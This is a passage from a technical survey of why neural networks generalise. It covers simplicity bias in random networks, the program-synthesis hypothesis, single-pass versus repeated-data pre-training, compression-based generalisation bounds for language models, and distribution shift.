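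Random networks at σ = 1 and σ = 8 both favour simple functions, but the bias at σ = 8 is too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If a random network computes each one with probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found approximately this pattern at σ = 1.

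A slightly weaker bias gives a very different result. If the probability of each function were proportional to 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at each level of complexity would grow as 2^(0.2K), and a complexity of 100 would be 65,536 times as likely as a complexity of 20. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that random networks nearly always computed one of them.

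In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function whose complexity exceeded a set limit. Error was lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. As they raised the limit further, the error of the learner that picks at random rose steadily, but the error of the networks with σ = 1 hardly changed. A strong enough preference for simple functions therefore made a strict limit unnecessary, as Wilson's account of soft biases would predict.

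Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. Their prediction for each level of complexity was

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)ᵐ,

where P(K) is the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K. The average covers the five functions of that complexity with the lowest errors. The first factor depends only on the network, and the second only on the target and the number of examples. Neither depends on the training algorithm.

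These predictions matched the main trends in networks trained by a variant of stochastic gradient descent, using 1,000 different starting points and training sets. The match held for three targets, several sizes of training set and both values of σ. Averaging over one function or fifty instead of five made little difference. For this small problem, a calculation that leaves out the optimiser therefore predicts roughly how complex the learned functions will be.

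Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also generalised worse as σ or the number of layers increased. When Mingard and colleagues corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, which made the target more complex, the advantage of the smaller σ shrank. This evidence is weaker because the image problems were too large for the full prediction. σ also determines where gradient descent starts, and Peleg and Hein had found that large starting weights can harm generalisation by making training stop too soon.

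Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks succeed because real data are structured and networks have a bias towards simple functions strong enough to offset the greater number of complex ones. Their Boolean experiments support both parts. Networks with a weaker bias did badly even on simple targets, and those with the stronger bias still did badly on complex ones. The conclusion concerns why large networks generalise at all, and they expect the optimiser to matter for further improvements, particularly through feature learning.

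### Do networks find compact programs?

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman suggests that real-world functions are simple because they are built from parts, and that deep learning works because it searches for compact programs that explain the data. Furman uses "program" to mean a computation composed of simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. Furman presents this as a hypothesis that many researchers already hold in some form.

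Composition can greatly reduce the curse of dimensionality. Suppose a function of 20 numbers combines them two at a time in a tree, which takes 19 two-input pieces. At the resolution used earlier, a table for each piece has 25 entries, so the whole function needs only 475 entries if we ignore how errors accumulate. A single table for all 20 numbers would need about 95 trillion. Furman also cites theorems showing that some functions need exponentially many parameters in a shallow network but only a moderate number in a deep one. These tend to be functions that a program would compute step by step.

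More direct evidence comes from looking inside trained networks. Nanda and colleagues found that a modular-addition network works by adding angles. In 2020, Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Its car detector combines units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies, and these combine units that respond to simpler shapes. The network uses the same edge detectors for many kinds of object. These examples show that training can find solutions built from reusable parts, but not that it usually does, and Furman acknowledges that such clear results are rare.

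The theoretical model for this kind of search is Solomonoff induction, which predicts using every possible program that agrees with the data, giving more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, and even approximate versions take exponential time. Furman hypothesises that gradient descent achieves something similar with a manageable amount of computation.

Furman admits having no explanation of how gradient descent, which moves in small steps, could search among programs, which cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. The essay suggests that simple programs may lie along downhill paths to more complex ones, which would let training build up a solution in stages, but Furman calls this speculative. There is also no precise definition of the program a network has learned. Its parameters can move gradually from implementing one program to implementing another, with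 no obvious point at which the program changes.

Readers of the essay pointed out that gradient descent fails to find some very short programs, such as parity, which takes only a few lines of code. Furman agreed and added pseudorandom functions, which are short programs whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell apart from random ones. If such functions exist, as cryptographers assume, no efficient training method can learn them, though a Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power could. A participant in an earlier discussion, *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, made a similar point about evolution, which also searches locally and has difficulty producing the wheel, even though the wheel is a simple idea. The hypothesis therefore also has to specify which short programs training can reach.

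Another reader objected to the word "program" because every setting of a network's parameters is already a program, and all settings of the same network take the same number of bits to store. The claim therefore seemed to be about simple functions. Furman replied that training depends on both which function the network computes and how it computes it. For example, the two versions of a·ReLU(wx) discussed earlier compute the same function but differ greatly in sharpness. The distinction helps explain how training reaches a solution, but accuracy on new inputs depends only on the function.

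The same reader noted that architecture and data augmentation affect generalisation, which suggests that networks need more than a general preference for simplicity to generalise. Furman agreed with commenters that the hypothesis relies on two separate facts, that networks favour simple solutions and that real tasks have them. The second is a fact about the world that studying networks alone cannot explain.

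### Is the missing theory about training or about data?

In 2026, researchers disagreed about which side of this match a theory should concentrate on. Simon and colleagues propose a theory of the training process, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. It would start from the equations of training and predict average values of broad quantities, such as the loss, without tracking every weight. They include the data among the basic components of a deep learning system, but acknowledge that data distributions are complex and that nobody has found a simple way to characterise them, even though researchers can inspect every training example.

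Some critics think the main thing missing from theories of training is an account of the data. These theories are mathematically sophisticated but still have few applications to large language models, which the critics take as a sign that much of the relevant complexity lies in the data. If a model trained on general text quickly learns a new task, the text and the task must share some structure. For example, writing Python is obviously more like writing Ruby than like designing a jet turbine, but no theory can yet derive that similarity from the loss functions of the three tasks.

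Others reply that the no-free-lunch argument applies equally to the learner, since a lookup table would learn nothing about unseen inputs no matter how well structured the data were. They also question whether a theory of data would be more useful in practice, because the shortcomings of one kind of theory are not evidence that another will succeed.

Mingard and colleagues show how the network's bias and the data could fit together, though the data's role is currently harder to measure. For functions of seven bits, they estimated both the bias and how closely functions of each complexity matched the target. For handwritten digits, they could still estimate the bias by sampling random networks, but they could not calculate the part that depends on the data.

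## Training on examples seen only once

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the model sees a fixed list of training examples many times. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) notes, however, that most pre-training, the long first stage of training a large language model, assumes a single pass over a large and varied collection of web text. In a single pass, the model sees almost every passage for the first time. The best objection to separating fitting from generalising is that if every training example is new, lowering the error on training examples amounts to lowering the error on new inputs.

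### The gradient on a fresh example

Let θ be the current parameters, and let (x, y) be a new example from the source P that had no influence on θ. Averaged over all the examples that might have come up, its gradient is

E[∇ℓ(f(x; θ), y)] = ∇E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)]

= ∇R(θ).

The first line swaps the average and the derivative, which is valid for the usual losses. The second line applies the definition of expected error. Apart from random noise, each step therefore follows the gradient of the expected error itself.

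The earlier descent inequality then applies to R instead of the training error. If g is the gradient on the fresh example and β limits how fast ∇R changes, then

E[R(θ − ηg)] ≤ R(θ) − η‖∇R(θ)‖² + (βη²/2) E‖g‖².

A small enough step lowers the expected error on average, but noise in the gradient reduces the range of step sizes for which the inequality guarantees a decrease. If β = 20, ‖∇R‖² = 4 and E‖g‖² = 400, the guarantee holds only for η below 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the exact gradient.

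The derivation fails when training reuses an example, because θ then depends on that example. Suppose the model is a single number θ that predicts y, where y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient on an example is θ − y, and the best setting is θ = 0. If θ starts at 0 and the first example has y = 1, a step of size 0.5 moves θ to 0.5. The gradient on a fresh example is now −0.5 or 1.5, averaging 0.5, so the next step moves θ back towards 0 on average. The gradient on the old example is −0.5, so reusing it moves θ further from 0, to 0.75. Over many passes, the gradients average to the gradient of the training error R̂, not of R.

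The objection is therefore correct about single-pass training. The loss on each example, measured just before the model trains on it, is an unbiased estimate of the current expected error. But the inequality guarantees only that the expected error falls, and reaching a low error could still take an impractical number of examples.

### Comparing fresh and reused images

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) tested how much difference it makes to reuse training examples. They trained one copy of a network on 50,000 images for 100 passes and another on 5 million images for one pass, with the same number of steps and the same settings. CIFAR-10 is too small for the single-pass run, so they used an image generator to produce 6 million similar pictures and another network to label them.

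They wrote the test error of the network trained on reused images as the test error of the network trained on fresh images plus the difference between the two. They measured this difference with the "soft error", which is 1 minus the probability that a network gives to the correct class. They stopped both runs once the network trained on reused images misclassified at most 1% of its training images, because after that it hardly changes, while the network trained on fresh images can keep improving.

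Up to that point the two copies had similar soft errors on test images, even when the copy trained on reused images did much better on those images than on new ones. Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the two soft errors were often within 3% of each other. Data augmentation and larger training sets helped mainly because the copy trained on reused images took longer to fit them, which gave it more time to improve.

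The comparison also covered a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, and a fully connected network that can represent every function the convolutional one can. Both fitted nearly all of the 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new ones. It also learned faster from fresh images. Each network's test performance was nearly the same whether its images were fresh or reused. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore propose asking why gradient descent lowers the expected error so quickly on fresh data, instead of why it picks a good fit. They say that theory does not yet explain this speed, or why training on fresh and reused images gives such similar test performance.

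The two networks can match closely even when neither generalises, since with random labels both do no better than chance. They differed more with small training sets and without data augmentation. In a linear regression with 20 examples and 1,000 input numbers, fresh data gave much better results than reused data. Even where the soft errors agreed, the test losses could differ greatly, because long training on reused images made the networks overconfident. Researchers usually judge language models by their loss, so the image results may not apply to them.

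### How many fresh examples a model needs

An unbiased gradient does not determine how many examples training needs. Suppose the lookup table is now trained on 30-bit strings, with a fresh random string at every step, half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 1. Each example sets the entry for its string to the correct answer and leaves the others unchanged. The entries start at 0, and after m examples the share still at 0 is about e^(−m/2³⁰). Halving the expected loss takes about 744 million examples, and reducing it to 1% of its starting value takes about 4.9 billion.

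Suppose the correct answer is the first bit, coded as +1 or −1. A linear model with one weight per bit can learn this rule from the same stream of examples. With a step size of 1/30, each example reduces the expected loss by a thirtieth on average, so the loss reaches 1% of its starting value after about 136 examples. Both models have smooth, convex losses and receive unbiased gradients, but the linear model learns about 36 million times as fast because all strings share its 30 weights and this rule suits that sharing. If every string had an independent random label instead, the table would eventually learn all the labels, but the linear model never would.

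Training on fresh examples does not solve the parity problem either. The gradient computed on fresh examples is an estimate of the gradient of the expected error, which contains almost no information about the hidden subset.

### When models reread their text

Single-pass training is becoming less common because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that each year the amount of web text grows by about 3%, while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold. Fine-tuning already often uses several passes. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists models fine-tuned with anywhere from two passes (Olmo 3) to 15 (LIMO).

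In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how much worse a model performs when it trains on repeated tokens instead of new ones. In every run, they trained a model with about 59 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens, but varied how many of those tokens were repeats. The table shows the loss on held-out text, in bits per byte, for two optimisers.

| Passes | Different tokens | Loss with Muon | Loss with AdamW |
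|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 billion | 1.113 | 1.153 |
| 2 | 1.6 billion | 1.115 | 1.154 |
| 4 | 0.8 billion | 1.124 | 1.158 |
| 8 | 0.4 billion | 1.161 | 1.189 |
| 16 | 0.2 billion | 1.280 | 1.283 |
| 32 | 0.1 billion | 1.868 | 1.761 |

Text reused for up to four passes was almost as good as fresh text. With 32 passes, the loss was far higher, and AdamW did better than Muon, although Muon had done better on fresh text. An optimiser that does better on fresh data therefore does not necessarily do better when data are scarce, at least in this comparison at a single model size.

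In a separate experiment, Chai and Xiong gave models of different sizes the same billion tokens. The held-out loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters, but after about 4 for one with 2 billion. Training past those points made the models worse at predicting new text.

How soon this happens depends strongly on the training procedure. Min also used a billion tokens, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. With batches of 512 sequences, the held-out loss was lowest after 8 passes, at 3.124. With batches of 64, it kept falling until pass 20, when it reached 2.977. Other changes, including joining the documents into new sequences on every pass and adding weight decay to the parameters that represent tokens, moved the minimum to pass 32 and lowered it to 2.946. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, which may partly explain why their larger models stopped improving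 so much earlier, although the two studies also used different text and optimisers.

Min's results also show that a better fit to the training data can come with worse generalisation. Late in training, batches of 16 gave a lower training loss than batches of 64 but a higher held-out loss. The largest batches had a wider gap between the two losses, which Min attributes to their less noisy gradients.

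Kim and colleagues found that regularisation matters even more when text is very scarce. Trained on 200 million tokens with the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned the weight decay for each model size, using up to about 30 times the usual strength, larger models did better throughout the range they tested.

Chai and Xiong also compared the usual method, in which the model trains on the whole collection before starting again, with one in which it trains on each portion several times in a row before moving on. The second method almost closed the gap between the loss on text the model had already trained on and the loss on new text, but it raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

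Even single-pass training usually repeats some text, because developers cannot remove every duplicate from web data. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, used repeated documents for 10% of the training tokens and varied how often each one appeared. Performance suffered most at an intermediate number of repetitions, on the order of a hundred for their largest model (344 million parameters). At that point, the model did only as well as one trained without repetition using 67% of the computation. Repeating many documents a few times, or very few documents thousands of times, generally did less harm.

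### Generalisation bounds for language models

A version of the earlier bound for functions with short descriptions puts an upper limit on a language model's generalisation gap if the model's encoding is short compared with its training data. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first such bounds that were better than random guessing. Early bounds treated whole documents as data points and required compressing models so heavily that they wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) instead used individual tokens, which are far more numerous, and gave useful bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

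Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened this approach. Their loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. Ignoring a negligible term, they limit the gap to

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by compression,

where V is the number of possible tokens, Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token, and C is the length of the model's code in nats divided by the number of training tokens.

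For a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter after compression and 50,000 possible tokens, they take C to be about 1/9. The four terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss of such a model is about 2 nats, so the bound limits the expected loss to about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45. The bound is well below the 11 or so nats that random guessing among all 50,000 tokens would give, but much higher than the loss developers measure on held-out text.

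*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) gives a shorter code. A student model generates candidate training text, and a teacher model, trained on real text, selects what the student trains on. Anyone with the student's starting point and the same random numbers can regenerate the candidates, so the code records only the teacher's choices. These take few bits when the two models make similar predictions. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the code used about 1 bit per parameter, for which the formula gives a gap of about 0.7 nats per token. The code's length grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so the bound improved as models became larger.

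Other methods currently give weaker guarantees. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an upper bound of 13.60 bits (about 9.4 nats) per token on the loss of Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, compared with 17.97 bits (about 12.5 nats) for random guessing.

Finzi and colleagues' bound concerns how well the model would predict a newly drawn next token at each position in the training text, with the preceding words held fixed. It does not cover entirely new documents, and it applies to a compressed and slightly altered version of the model. The bound in *Requential Coding* likewise applies to the student, not to a model trained in the ordinary way.

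Neither bound relies on the unbiased gradient from single-pass training. Like the earlier bound, both leave open why the trained model has a short code, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) instead explicitly assume that the text follows a particular statistical model, and prove a bound for transformers trained on such text.

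The code in *Requential Coding* also gets longer when a model trains on the same text again. In an experiment with 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling over several passes, but the penalty for the longer code grew faster, so the bound was lowest after about one pass. The bound correctly predicted that the gap between training and held-out loss would grow. But Min's held-out loss kept improving for many passes, so the pass with the lowest bound may not be the best point to stop training.

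### Inputs from a different source

Even an unlimited supply of fresh examples does not determine how the model behaves on other kinds of input. Suppose a model tells dogs from cats using two features, x₁ for the animal's shape and x₂ for the background. Every dog in the source is outdoors and every cat is indoors, so both features are +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The model outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and a positive output means "dog".

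Any weights that add up to 1 have an expected error of 0 on this source. Every gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so training never changes the difference between them. The table shows what three models predict for a dog indoors, whose features are (1, −1).

| Starting weights | Final weights | Expected error on the source | Output for a dog indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 (undecided) |
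| (1, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0 | 2 (dog) |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0 | −2 (cat) |

More examples from the same source would not help, because none of them shows a dog indoors. Zhao therefore treats changes in the source as raising questions beyond approximation, optimisation and ordinary generalisation.

Nakkiran and colleagues' image data provide a real example of similar scores on one source and different scores on another. To check how closely their synthetic pictures resembled CIFAR-10, they trained the same kind of network, a ResNet18, on 50,000 images from each collection and tested both networks on both:

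| Training images | Errors on synthetic images | Errors on CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.6% | 5.0% |

The two networks' error rates differed by only one percentage point on synthetic images, but on real photographs the network trained on synthetic images made more than twice as many errors as the other. Because the networks had different training images, this is weaker evidence than a comparison of networks trained on the same data. It still shows that two networks with similar error rates on one source of images can have different error rates on another, even when the two sources look much alike.

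Language models face such a change whenever they generate text. During pre-training, the preceding words come from existing text, but as a model writes a long answer, more and more of them are its own. Finzi and colleagues suggest that comparing the quality of generated and natural text may therefore be more relevant than bounding the loss on natural text.
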